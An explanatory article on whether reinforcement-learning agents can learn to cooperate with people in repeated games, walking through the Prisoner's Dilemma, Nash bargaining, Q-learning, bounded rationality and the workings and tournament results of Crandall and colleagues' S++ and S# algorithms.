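# Can reinforcement-learning agents learn to cooperate with people, and what limits them?

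## Repeated games, learning agents and bounded rationality

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a program learns what to do from the rewards that follow its actions, rather than from a list of correct answers. Some of its best-known successes came in chess and Go, where one side's gain is the other's loss. When a program deals with people on someone's behalf, such as when arranging a schedule or merging into traffic, the two sides' interests usually overlap only in part. Both would do better by cooperating, but either could take advantage of the other. Researchers in computer science, economics and psychology have studied whether a learning program can establish and maintain cooperation in such situations, often by having the program and a person play a simple game many times.

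*Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) gave one of the more optimistic answers. It presented an algorithm, S# (pronounced "S sharp"), that learned to cooperate with people in several repeated games. Understanding why this was hard takes a little game theory and learning theory.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma, once and repeated

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players each choose to cooperate or to defect, at the same moment and without seeing the other's choice. Crandall and colleagues compared learning algorithms in a version with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5:

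| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | 3 each | 0 for the first, 5 for the second |
| **First player defects** | 5 for the first, 0 for the second | 1 each |

A player gets a higher payoff by defecting whatever the partner does: 5 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. If both players reason this way, each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

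A repeated game, in which the same players meet in the same situation again and again, changes the calculation, because the partner can answer today's move tomorrow. Take the harshest possible partner, one who cooperates until the first defection and then defects for ever. Let *p* be the chance that another round follows the present one. Cooperating throughout earns 3 in every round, which comes to 3/(1 − *p*) on average. Defecting now earns 5, and then 1 in each later round, for a total of 5 + *p*/(1 − *p*). Cooperation does at least as well when

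$$p \ge \frac{5-3}{5-1} = 0.5$$

At exactly 0.5 the game lasts two rounds on average, and the two plans tie: 3 + 3 against 5 + 1.

The argument for cooperation works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If both know that the game ends at round 50, each does best to defect in that round. Cooperating in round 49 then can't earn a reward, so they should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Crandall and colleagues therefore model the game as repeating for an unknown number of rounds.

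It also shows only that cooperation can last once it exists. Two players who always defect are also in a stable position, since neither gains by changing alone. A repeated game can have infinitely many stable arrangements that split the benefits differently, and a learner has to find a good one with a partner who may prefer another.

### What counts as cooperating

It is obvious which outcome counts as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in many other games, so Crandall and colleagues define mutual cooperation as both players carrying out the Nash bargaining solution. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) asked which deal two people should agree on when several would benefit both. He set a few conditions: the players never settle for a deal when another would leave both better off, they gain equally when their positions are symmetrical, and ruling out deals they would not have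 chosen makes no difference. The only rule that satisfies all of these is to pick the outcome that maximises the product of the two players' gains over what each would get without an agreement.

Crandall and colleagues define that baseline as the payoff a player can guarantee whatever the partner does. Here it is 1 for each player, because defecting always earns at least 1 and cooperating may earn 0. Three ways of playing compare as follows.

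| Arrangement | Average payoffs | Gains over 1 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate every round | 3 and 3 | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| Alternate between (5,0) and (0,5) | 2.5 and 2.5 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |
| Alternate between (5,0) and (3,3) | 4 and 1.5 | 3 and 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last arrangement has a larger total than taking turns (5.5 against 5) but scores lower, because the product falls quickly when one side gets very little. The rule doesn't require equal gains. In Nash's example, two men barter small possessions such as a book, a pen and a knife, and the solution gives one a gain of 12 units and the other 5. The rule also doesn't always select the outcome where both players "cooperate" in the everyday sense. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 8 instead of 5, taking turns would average 4 each, for a product of 9, and would beat steady cooperation. Players who can't talk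 may find it hard to coordinate this kind of turn-taking.

Nash assumed "highly rational" bargainers who know each other's preferences completely. Crandall and colleagues don't need this assumption because they use his bargaining solution only as a benchmark, counting the share of rounds in which a pair played it. This share seems to reflect what players care about, since its correlation with their payoffs was 0.909 in the last of the three user studies.

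### Learning from reward

Charpentier, Élie and Remlinger (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning in Economics and Finance*, trace reinforcement back to Edward Thorndike's experiments with cats around the start of the twentieth century. A cat in a closed box pawed at levers and cords until something opened the door, and over repeated trials it escaped faster. A reinforcement-learning program also learns by trial and error. It observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state. From this experience it builds a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. It must balance exploring actions it knows little about with exploiting those that have brought rewards. It must also work out which earlier action led to a delayed reward, which matters a good deal in repeated games, where a defection may lower rewards some rounds later.

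Q-learning, one of the standard algorithms, keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for every state *s* and action *a*: its estimate of the total reward from taking that action and choosing well from then on. After each action it makes one correction:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here *r* is the reward just received and *s′* is the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how far one experience moves the estimate. γ sets the weight given to future rewards, as the chance of another round did above. The quantity in square brackets is the difference between the estimate based on this experience and the previous estimate.

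Suppose that α is 0.1, γ is 0.9 and every estimate starts at 0. Both players cooperated in the last round, and the agent now tries defecting while its partner cooperates again. The reward is 5, and the estimate for defecting becomes 0 + 0.1 × (5 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = 0.5. Cooperating would have raised the estimate for cooperating only to 0.3, so after one try of each, defection looks better. If the partner is the unforgiving one described earlier, the true values are 30 for cooperating (3 a round, discounted) and 14 for defecting (5 now, then 1 a round), so the agent has ranked the two actions in the wrong order. It also can't repeat the experiment in the same game, because the partner stops cooperating after the first defection.

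Over many games against the same fixed partner, a Q-learner would eventually correct this mistake. The usual theory assumes that the reward and the next state follow from the present state and action by a rule that may involve chance but doesn't change. A partner who is also learning breaks that assumption. Defection earns 5 for as long as the partner cooperates, but the partner discovers that cooperating earns 0 and stops, and from then on defection earns 1. The agent's old estimate is now wrong because the partner has changed, and when the agent adjusts, its new behaviour makes the partner's estimates out of date in turn. This process can easily end in mutual defection, since a player who tries cooperating alone gets 0 instead of 1 and learns not to try again.

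Many learning algorithms need thousands of rounds before they cooperate, if they ever do. Crandall and colleagues tested several algorithms against copies of themselves in the 0-1-3-5 game, averaging over 50 trials, and made similar comparisons across two-player, two-action games in general. Only S++, which is S# without the ability to talk, quickly formed successful relationships with other algorithms across the whole set of games.

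Training an agent against copies of itself, called self-play, is also common. A copy is free, always available and improves as the agent improves. In a two-player game of pure conflict, a strategy that even a perfect opponent can't beat is also safe against weaker opponents. Self-play gives no such guarantee in cooperative games. Two copies that keep meeting in a corridor can learn to pass on the left every time, earn a perfect score, and then collide with the first person who keeps to the right. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the copies share their habits of retaliating and forgiving, but a human partner probably has different ones. A high score in self-play is therefore rather weak evidence that the agent will cooperate well with anyone else.

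### Bounded rationality

Even in this small game, no player could work through every strategy. A player who remembers only the last round has 32 fixed rules to choose from (a first move, plus a reply to each of the four possible outcomes). With two rounds of memory there are about 2 million, and with three about 4 × 10²⁵. In the first experiment that Crandall and colleagues ran with people, each game lasted only a little over 50 rounds.

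In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the American social scientist Herbert Simon objected that economic theory credited people with knowledge and computing skill they don't have. He proposed studying how an organism could choose sensibly with the information and computing capacity it actually has. He called this bounded rationality, a term that dates from 1957, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*.

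One of Simon's examples is the sale of a house. Offers arrive one at a time, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. To set the best acceptance price, the seller would need to know the probability of every offer on every later day. A real seller picks a price, takes the first offer that reaches it, and adjusts the price as offers come in. By 1956 Simon was calling this kind of choice satisficing. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, define it as searching for an option that meets an aspiration level, or threshold for "good enough", without optimising. Simon expected this level to rise when satisfactory options are easy to find and to fall when they are scarce, so that a searcher who starts out too ambitious still settles on something.

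Simon did a rough test of the method on two chess positions, looking for a good move instead of the best one. There were about 10²⁴ legal continuations over the next sixteen moves (eight by each side), but examining fewer than 100 was enough.

These limits apply to both people and machines. Simon wrote mainly about people, but he thought his definitions might also guide the design of computers for problems far beyond what computing equipment could calculate exactly. A faster computer helps with the calculation, but it does not supply the missing knowledge of the partner or make a person willing to play ten thousand rounds. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023), in *(Ir)rationality in AI*, add that designers should not build machines that rely on others being perfectly rational, given how people actually reason. In level-*k* thinking, one model of how people reason about each other, people stop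 after a few steps. A level-1 player gives the best reply to a naive partner, a level-2 player gives the best reply to a level-1 player, and so on. A machine that plays the best reply to an ideal reasoner can do badly against a level-1 player.

Satisficing can sustain cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent that aspires to 3 and is getting 3 from mutual cooperation has no reason to change its behavior, whereas an agent seeking the best immediate payoff keeps trying to get 5 by defecting. But an agent that aspires to only 1 will be content with mutual defection, so the outcome depends heavily on where the aspiration level starts and how fast it changes.

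### Two kinds of cooperation problem

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The corridor is a common-interest task. Both players receive the same reward, so neither can gain by cheating, and the only difficulty is coordinating. They solve it with a convention, an arbitrary but shared way of acting, such as keeping to the right.

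The literature uses "cooperation" for both common-interest and mixed-motive tasks, but results from one do not automatically carry over to the other. An agent that has learned to read its partner's movements and adapt to them may be an excellent teammate in a common-interest task, but a selfish partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma can exploit its readiness to accommodate. Skill at retaliating against cheats is useless in the corridor, where a partner who steps the wrong way has made an honest mistake and any punishment hurts both players equally. Crandall and colleagues designed S# for mixed-motive tasks, and pointed out that earlier work with people had concentrated on beating them or working with them toward a shared goal.

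The distinction between mixed-motive games and common-interest tasks is not perfectly sharp, because mixed-motive games usually include a coordination problem. For example, two people who have agreed to take turns getting the better outcome still have to decide who goes first. But a common-interest task contains no temptation to cheat, so success at it can't show that an agent would handle that temptation.

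### What a successful agent would have to do

According to Crandall and colleagues, an algorithm must meet three requirements to cooperate with people. It must be general enough to do well in a wide variety of games. It must be flexible enough to form effective relationships with people and machines whose behaviour it doesn't know in advance, which includes deterring partners who would exploit it and winning over those who are merely distrustful. It must also learn fast enough to do this within a few rounds.

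The researchers measured generality and flexibility by comparing 25 algorithms. The generality score is the percentage of game types, classified by payoff structure and length (100, 1,000 or 50,000 rounds), in which an algorithm earned the highest or second-highest average payoff of the 25. The flexibility score is the percentage of partners with which it did so. Both scores depend on rank, so an algorithm can score well by outranking weak algorithms. The partners in the flexibility score were also programs, so measuring performance with people required separate experiments. The researchers measured speed by counting how many rounds a pair took to reach two consecutive rounds of mutual cooperation.

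The three demands conflict because an agent with only a few rounds to learn must start with strong expectations about the game and its partner, and expectations that fit one partner will mislead it about the next.

Researchers disagree about whether an agent can meet all three demands, and how. Crandall and colleagues hold that a fairly simple learning algorithm is enough if it can also exchange cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs. Others hold that an agent has to learn from records of human play, because people have habits that self-play won't reveal. Some disagree, arguing that training with a sufficiently varied set of simulated partners can replace human data. The most sceptical view, supported by formal results, is that no learner with limited time and computation can suit every partner.

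## How a simple learning algorithm can negotiate cooperation

According to Crandall and colleagues, people cooperate by relying on intuition, cultural norms, emotions, signals and dispositions that evolved long ago. They argued that a machine could likewise cooperate using a few well-chosen mechanisms, without great computing power. In a preprint of their 2018 paper, they said that S# cooperates "without complex opponent modeling or higher-order theories of mind". For example, it does not reason about what its partner expects it to do next.

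Crandall and colleagues credit three mechanisms for S#'s success: a varied set of ready-made strategies, an unusual rule for choosing among them, and the exchange of messages. S++ has only the first two.

S++ is an expert algorithm. An "expert" here is a ready-made strategy or a simple learner that supplies a move for every situation in the game. The algorithm follows one expert at a time and uses the resulting payoffs to decide which to follow next. This shrinks the problem a great deal. Instead of millions of possible rules, S++ has thirteen experts to choose from. It works in a loop:

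1. Before play begins, S++ computes its experts from a description of the game.
2. It estimates each expert's potential, the highest average payoff that the expert could reasonably earn.
3. It sets aside every expert whose potential is below its aspiration level, the average payoff it currently treats as achievable.
4. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for *m* rounds.
5. It revises the aspiration level in light of what it earned, updates the experts, and returns to step 2.

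### Computing the experts

The description of the game includes the available moves, both players' payoffs, and the way in which one situation leads to another. S++ first works out what the two players could achieve if a single planner controlled both of them. The planner maximises a weighted sum of the payoffs:

$$y^{\omega} = \omega\, r_{\text{own}} + (1-\omega)\, r_{\text{partner}}$$

The weight ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much S++'s own payoff counts. Here is the sum for each outcome of the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, listing S++'s payoff first:

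| Outcome | ω = 0.1 | ω = 0.5 | ω = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3), both cooperate | 3 | **3** | 3 |
| (5, 0), only the partner cooperates | 0.5 | 2.5 | **4.5** |
| (0, 5), only S++ cooperates | **4.5** | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| (1, 1), both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each of the three weights leads to a different plan. Mutual cooperation has the largest sum for any weight between 0.4 and 0.6. Mutual defection never has the largest sum, because both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

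The same method works when a round consists of several moves. The planner then has to count the later consequences of a move as well as its immediate payoff:

$$Q^{\omega}(s,a) = y^{\omega}(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V^{\omega}(s')$$

Here *a* is a pair of moves, one by each player, *P* is the probability that it leads from situation *s* to situation *s′*, and *V* is the value of the best plan from there. This resembles Q-learning, but S++ is given the probabilities and payoffs in advance, so it can calculate the values before the first round instead of learning them by trial and error. Standard methods do this in polynomial time, meaning the work grows at a manageable rate with the size of the problem.

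S++ then adds compromises in which the players alternate between two of these plans. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these compromises give average payoffs of (4, 1.5), (1.5, 4) and (2.5, 2.5). S++ leaves out longer cycles because a partner would find them hard to recognise.

There are now six possible compromises, and S++ keeps five:

- One is the compromise closest to an egalitarian outcome, which here is (3, 3).
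- Two are the best compromise for S++ and the best for the partner, provided that the other player gets at least its guaranteed payoff of 1. These are (4, 1.5) and (1.5, 4).
- The last two are chosen to make the payoffs of the selected compromises as different as possible. That rule would favour (5, 0) and (0, 5) here, since (2.5, 2.5) lies close to (3, 3).

Each of the five compromises becomes two experts, an expectant follower and a trigger strategy. The expectant follower plays its part of the compromise and relies on the partner to play the rest. The trigger strategy does the same but punishes a partner who profits by deviating. Crandall (2014), in *Towards Minimizing Disappointment in Repeated Games*, explains why an agent needs both kinds. Strategies that lead, by making an offer and enforcing it, do well with a partner who adapts, but the agent needs a strategy that follows when the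 partner is enforcing its own offer.

Three more experts bring the total to thirteen. One is the maximin strategy, which secures the highest payoff that S++ can guarantee whatever the partner does. Another is a preventative strategy, probably the one that Oudah, Babushkin and colleagues call Bouncer in *Learning to Interact with a Human Partner*. Bouncer tries to keep the difference between the two players' payoffs small.

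The last expert is a model-based reinforcement learner, which builds a model of how its surroundings respond and uses it to plan. *Learning in Repeated Games* (Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues, 2014) describes how the expert counts what its partner did after each possible outcome of the previous round. If the partner cooperated after 8 of the last 10 rounds of mutual cooperation, the expert estimates a 0.8 chance that the partner will cooperate after mutual cooperation. It then computes the best reply to all these estimates together. When the partner always cooperates, this expert quickly learns to always defect.

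The set therefore includes unconditional cooperation, a forgiving form of tit-for-tat, exploitative strategies and, through the learner, constant defection. It doesn't require S++ to be fair. Whether S++ ends up cooperating depends on how well these experts perform with its partner.

### Making an offer worth accepting

A trigger strategy has to make deviation unprofitable without ending the relationship. When the partner gains by deviating, the strategy switches to the play that minimizes the partner's best possible payoff, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma is defection. It keeps punishing the partner until the partner has earned less since deviating than it would have by keeping to the deal.

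Suppose that the deal is mutual cooperation, and the partner defects once and then goes on defecting while S++ punishes it:

| Round | Partner's payoff after defecting | Partner's payoff from cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 1: the defection | 5 | 3 |
| 2: punishment | 1 | 3 |
| 3: punishment | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 9 |

After one round of punishment, the partner has a total of 6 whether it defected or cooperated, so it has lost nothing by defecting. After a second round, it has 7 instead of the 9 it would have earned by cooperating, and S++ then goes back to cooperating.

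Crandall implemented an earlier version of this rule with a counter that he called guilt. With the payoffs used here, the defection raises guilt from 0 to 2.5, which is the partner's gain of 2 plus an extra 0.5 that prevents a tie. Each round of punishment then lowers guilt by 2, because the partner earns 1 instead of 3. Guilt falls to 0.5 and then to 0, its minimum, so the punishment again lasts two rounds.

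A partner who cooperates in the second round, during the punishment, ends it after that round. It earns 0 in that round, for a total of 5, compared with 6 for cooperating in both rounds. This leniency slightly weakens the threat. If *p* is again the chance of another round, defecting once and then accepting one round of punishment earns 5 over the two rounds, on average, while cooperating earns 3 + 3*p*. Cooperation is therefore at least as good only when *p* is 2/3 or more, compared with 1/2 against a partner who never forgives. In a 50-round game the difference hardly matters, and a forgiving strategy can recover from a partner's early mistake or experiment.

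The same threat can also enforce an unfair deal. In one trigger strategy, S++ offers to alternate between (5, 0) and (3, 3), which would give S++ an average of 4 a round and its partner 1.5. The partner gets only about 1 a round if it refuses, so it should accept if it is interested only in its own payoff. The threat fails against such a partner only when the partner can get more by refusing. For example, no punishment can make it accept 0 in every round when it can guarantee itself 1 by defecting.

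A partner may also fail to work out that accepting a deal is worthwhile. The 2014 version of S++ had no trigger strategy for the (4, 1.5) deal because a partner who responds only to the last pair of moves would not learn to accept it. The 2018 description includes among the five the compromise that is best for S++, so it covers this deal.

### Choosing which expert to follow

S++ mostly learns which expert to follow. It chooses based on each expert's potential, ρ. In Crandall's version, a trigger strategy's potential is what S++ would earn if the partner gave its best reply. A follower's potential is the value of its compromise if the partner's recent moves fit that compromise, and 0 otherwise. The learner's potential is its current estimate of its payoff, and the maximin strategy's is the payoff it guarantees.

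S++ compares these potentials with the aspiration level, α, and keeps the experts that reach it:

$$E(t) = \{\,e_j \in E : \rho_j(t) \ge \alpha(t)\,\}$$

At the start α equals the highest potential of any expert. After following an expert for *m* rounds and earning an average of *R*, S++ revises it:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \lambda^m \alpha + (1-\lambda^m)R$$

λ is a number between 0 and 1. The closer it is to 1, the more slowly the aspiration level responds to experience.

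With illustrative values of λ = 0.9 and *m* = 2, λ² is 0.81. Suppose the aspiration level starts at 4, the value of the unfair deal, and the partner refuses the deal and defects, so S++ earns 1 a round. After two rounds the aspiration level is 0.81 × 4 + 0.19 × 1 = 3.43. The fair trigger strategy is worth only 3, so it is not yet eligible. After two more rounds the level is 0.81 × 3.43 + 0.19 × 1 = 2.97, and the fair trigger strategy becomes eligible.

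If payoffs stayed at 1, the aspiration level would go on falling, and further experts would qualify:

| Rounds played | Aspiration level | Trigger strategies now eligible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | (4, 1.5) |
| 2 | 3.43 | (4, 1.5) |
| 4 | 2.97 | (4, 1.5) and (3, 3) |
| 18 | 1.45 | (4, 1.5), (3, 3) and (1.5, 4) |

The process looks a lot like bargaining. S++ starts with the deal that is best for itself and considers less favourable ones as that deal fails. It can do this without information about why the partner refused.

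How fast this happens depends heavily on λ. Crandall used 0.99 in his experiments. With the same starting level and the same payoffs, the fair expert would then become eligible only after 41 rounds, which is most of a 50-round game. Other payoffs along the way would change the figure, but Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues did observe a delay in Chicken. In this game, each player gains by standing firm if the other gives way, and both do worst if neither does. Two copies of S++ spent the early rounds trying to exploit each other, and sometimes needed more than 50 rounds to reach the outcome that was good for both. Two copies learned to cooperate faster in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where that version of S++ had no trigger strategy for the unfair deal.

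Several experts may be eligible at once. S++ chooses among them with an older algorithm called S, which is a form of satisficing. In Crandall's version, S keeps the current expert with probability

$$\min\left(1,\ (R/\alpha)^m\right)$$

and otherwise picks an eligible expert at random. If S++ has just earned 1 a round for two rounds and its aspiration level is 3.43, it keeps the expert with a probability of about 0.09. At an aspiration level of 2.97 the random pick could still land on the unfair offer, so becoming eligible doesn't guarantee that the fair expert is chosen.

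Once the fair expert succeeds, S++ stays with it. When both players cooperate, S++ earns 3 a round, which is above its aspiration level of 2.97, so it keeps the expert with probability 1. The aspiration level then rises towards 3 but never passes it. Crandall and colleagues call this behaviour loyalty. Many reinforcement learners lack it because they keep trying random actions in search of something better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, trying something other than cooperation means defecting, and the partner may retaliate.

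The aspiration level also keeps S++ from looking erratic. Crandall found that other expert algorithms spent many early rounds trying experts that did badly. The constant changes made no sense to the partner, so it couldn't learn what to expect or find a compromise. The aspiration level leaves S++ fewer experts to choose from in the early rounds, so its behaviour is easier to predict.

Another problem is that many expert algorithms try to minimise regret, which usually compares an agent's payoff with what its best expert would have earned against *the moves that the partner actually made*. This works well if the partner would have made the same moves whatever the agent did, but it can mislead an agent whose partner reacts. Crandall gives the example of 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies its partner's last move. In the payoffs used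 here, constant cooperation earns 3 a round and constant defection earns 1.2. Yet constant defection has no regret, while constant cooperation has a regret of 2 a round, because regret is calculated as if tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating with an agent that always defected, which would have earned that agent 5 a round.

Crandall's version also had two rules that override the choice of expert. One returns control to the model-based learner if it is eligible and has the best record so far. The other makes S++ play the maximin strategy if its total payoff falls more than 100 below what that strategy would have guaranteed, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an exploited player loses at most 0.2 a round against its guarantee, so this safety rule can't take effect until after 500 rounds. It limits losses in very long games, but in a game with a person, S++ has to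 rely on punishment and on changing experts.

The choice rule loosely resembles what psychologists call recognition-primed decision-making, in which experienced people recognise a familiar kind of situation and take the first workable course of action. Both the experts and the rule for choosing among them seem to matter. Crandall and colleagues found that algorithms with conventional selection rules formed effective relationships in far fewer situations, even with the same thirteen experts to choose from.

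### Turning internal events into speech

The algorithm described so far, S++, can make an offer only through its moves. A person who sees it defect twice can't easily tell whether this is temporary punishment or selfishness, whereas S# tells the partner which it is.

Most learning algorithms would have trouble putting what they have learned into words. A Q-learner's estimate of 0.5 for defecting, for example, doesn't translate into a promise or a complaint. The experts in S++ are easier to describe because each trigger strategy represents a particular deal, specifies what both players should do, and has definite moments at which punishment begins and ends.

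S# gives every expert a finite-state machine, which is a list of states with rules for which event moves the machine from one state to another and which phrase, if any, goes with the change. The phrase depends on both the state and the event, so S# can taunt its partner about a low payoff during punishment but say nothing about one at other times.

Oudah and colleagues published the full table for an earlier version, which a small humanoid robot spoke aloud. These are the main events for the trigger strategy that enforces a fair deal:

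| Event | What the robot said |
|---|---|
| The algorithm selects this expert | A proposal to cooperate and a threat to punish |
| Its payoff reaches the aspiration level | Praise, such as "Excellent!" |
| The partner profits by deviating | An insult, the move it had expected, and a threat |
| The partner loses out during punishment | A taunt, such as "Serves you right, jerk" |
| The punishment is complete | "I forgive you", and a reminder that cooperation pays both |

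Suppose both players cooperate in the first round and the partner then defects. The robot proposes the deal before the first round and praises the outcome afterwards. When the partner defects, the robot insults and threatens them. It taunts them during the two rounds of punishment, then says it forgives them and returns to the deal. If cooperation continues, it offers praise for a few more rounds and then stops talking, since there is nothing left to negotiate.

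The follower version of the same deal has no punishment to announce, so it uses reproachful phrases, such as "That was not fair!", instead of threats.

Some of these phrases give feedback on what has already happened, such as praise or a complaint. Others are for planning, and state what the algorithm will do or what the partner should do. Oudah and colleagues expected that most learning algorithms could, with some care, produce feedback, because it requires little more than comparing a payoff with an expectation. Planning requires a strategy that can be expressed in a sentence.

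Crandall and colleagues wanted the speech in S# to work in any game, match what S# does, and make sense to people. They based it on five ideas that apply in every repeated game: how well a player is doing, what is fair, what each player should do, punishment, and forgiveness. When a round consists of one move by each player, S# can propose the exact moves. When rounds involve more moves, it describes the deal in general terms. In one test game, for instance, two players take turns choosing from nine blocks, trying to collect valuable sets of three. S# suggests cooperating, or says which player should get the higher payoff, and leaves the partner to work out the individual choices.

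S#'s words match its actions because the same expert supplies both the move and the phrase, so a threat to punish describes what that expert will do. But S++ sometimes switches experts, so S# can still abandon a plan it has proposed and cause conflict with the other player. Oudah and colleagues dealt with this by having the robot announce that it had changed its mind. If the switch left a threatened punishment unfinished, the robot said something like "I'll let you off this time."

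### Responding to a partner's proposals

Oudah and colleagues' robot could talk but ignored what the person said. S# also uses the partner's proposals to narrow its choice of expert. At the start of each round, both players choose messages from a fixed list, and each sees the other's messages only after sending its own. They then choose their moves.

When the partner proposes a plan, S# looks for experts whose own plan agrees with it. Call this set *E*<sub>cong</sub>, for "congruent". S# then requires an expert both to agree with the proposal and to reach the aspiration level:

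$$E(t) = \{\,e_j \in E_{\text{cong}}(t) : \rho_j(t) \ge \alpha(t)\,\}$$

If no expert passes both tests, S# ignores the proposal and chooses as S++ would.

In the worked example, the aspiration level had fallen to 2.97 and both the fair and the unfair trigger strategies were eligible. Without communication, S++ might pick either. If the partner proposes that both players cooperate, only the experts built on (3, 3) match the proposal, so S# drops the unfair strategy and the players coordinate without having to guess.

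However, a proposal has no effect if it offers S# a lower payoff than its current aspiration level. The same offer of mutual cooperation would have failed two rounds earlier, when the aspiration level was 3.43. A proposal that S# cooperate while the partner defects would also fail, because its payoff to S# is 0. Proposals speed up agreement only after the aspiration level has fallen far enough for S# to accept the deal.

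A dishonest partner could exploit S#'s listening by proposing cooperation and then defecting in every round. Once the aspiration level is 3 or lower, S# would keep accepting the proposal. Its low payoffs would only lower the aspiration level further, so an offer worth 3 would still look acceptable. S# therefore tracks whether the partner carries out its own proposals, and listens less often the more the partner breaks them.

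S# applies a similar rule to its own speech. If the partner repeatedly fails to follow its proposals, it stops making them. Crandall and colleagues justify this on the grounds that a partner who knows what S# is about to do can take advantage of it, and that people also use silence to punish others and show displeasure.

Under both rules, talk counts only while actions back it up. This means a pair that starts badly loses some of its best means of repairing the relationship. A partner who breaks several promises and then decides to cooperate may have to show it through moves alone, much as with S++.

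### How far this is reinforcement learning

Crandall and colleagues describe the algorithm behind S# as reinforcement learning, and in a basic sense it is. S++ changes its behaviour in response to the payoffs it receives. The update of the aspiration level even has the same form as the correction in Q-learning, as rearranging it shows:

$$\alpha \leftarrow \alpha + (1-\lambda^m)(R-\alpha)$$

S++ updates its estimate of what it can earn by moving it a fraction of the way toward what it earned. With λ = 0.9 and *m* = 2, that fraction is 0.19.

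S++ learns in a rather limited way, because it mainly learns which existing strategy to follow, whereas Q-learning builds one from scratch. Crandall (2015), in *Robust Learning for Repeated Stochastic Games via Meta-Gaming*, says that computing a handful of experts reduces the game to "a bandit problem", in which a gambler has to find out by playing which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. The main exception is the model-based learner, which works out a strategy from the partner's behaviour. But it is only one of the thirteen experts, and Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that two copies of a learner of this type soon settled into mutual defection when they played the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

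The designers supplied most of what makes S# cooperative. They decided that it should consider compromises of differing fairness, punish a deviation just long enough to make it unprofitable, and then forgive. They also wrote the phrases it uses. S# did not have to learn from experience that retaliation followed by forgiveness can sustain cooperation.

This head start probably explains much of its speed. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues ran each of eight algorithms against copies of itself, and only S++ reached mutual cooperation within 100 rounds. The comparison is a fair test of which algorithm a person could usefully play with, but a less fair test of learning, since several of the slower algorithms had to find a strategy from scratch.

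The designers of S# wrote one general procedure, rather than a strategy for each game, that takes in a game's payoffs and produces the offers, the punishments and most of the speech. The same procedure works for all 144 basic types of game with two players and two moves each, and for longer games such as the one with the blocks. It assumes that repeated games allow similar compromises, from one-sided to fair, even when their rules look very different. If that is true, an agent in a new game only needs to learn which of these compromises its partner will accept, and a few dozen rounds may be enough for that.

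The assumption that S# has access to the partner's payoffs is harder to defend. S# needs some estimate of what each outcome is worth to the other player to compute a fair compromise or calculate how long to punish. *Learning to compete, coordinate, and cooperate in repeated games using reinforcement learning* (Crandall and Goodrich, 2011) had addressed the harder problem in which a learner sees its partner's actions but not the partner's payoffs. Its algorithm, M-Qubed, eventually performed very well but often needed many rounds to do so.

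Crandall tested cases between these extremes by giving the players mistaken estimates of each other's payoffs. The tests used 50 randomly generated games with three moves per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.15 in one condition and 0.30 in the other. Algorithms that relied on a single precomputed deal did clearly worse in both conditions, while S++ did only slightly worse. Crandall attributes this to S++ having many deals available and evaluating them throughout play, so one miscalculated deal does less damage.

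S++ can therefore work with rough estimates, at least when its partners are other programs, but someone still has to provide those estimates. In the experiments with people, both players could see the payoffs, and the researchers paid participants according to what they earned. When people bargain over a schedule or a price, there is no payoff table, and they may care about being treated fairly as well as about the result. An agent like S# would need that information before it could compute its first offer.

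## What happened when the algorithm played with people

Crandall and colleagues tested S++ with other programs before they tried it with people.

### Twenty-five algorithms play each other

The researchers drew their 25 algorithms from economics, evolutionary biology and computer science, and had them play one another in all 144 types of two-player, two-action game.

They used six measures of success. Three were calculated directly from the payoffs: an algorithm's average payoff over all games and partners, the share of partners with which it earned the most of the 25 algorithms, and its worst relative result. The other three tested whether an algorithm would still do well as the mix of partners changed. One simulated a population over 10,000 generations, with successful algorithms becoming more common, and two were elimination tournaments.

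Six measures at three game lengths make 18 rankings. S++ came first in 15 of them and second in the other three. Here is how it compares with some of the others:

| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff: 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds | 50,000 rounds | Mean of all 18 ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Bully | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.8 |
| M-Qubed | 14 | 20 | 4 | 13.2 |
| Q-learning | 17 | 17 | 7 | 14.4 |
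| Generous tit-for-tat | 11 | 14 | 22 | 15.3 |
| Exp3 | 19 | 23 | 11 | 17.2 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9 | 17 | 24 | 17.6 |
| Random moves | 24 | 25 | 25 | 24.4 |

Generous tit-for-tat sometimes forgives a defection. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats a move that scored well and drops one that didn't. Both are strong in the Prisoner's Dilemma but were mediocre across all the games, and they ranked lower as the games got longer because they don't adapt to their partner. Q-learning and M-Qubed did well only in the 50,000-round games. GIGA-WoLF and WMA, which minimise regret as Exp3 does, had mean ranks of 18.1 and 19.2. Regret minimisation is central to champion poker programs, but in two-player poker neither player can gain by cooperating.

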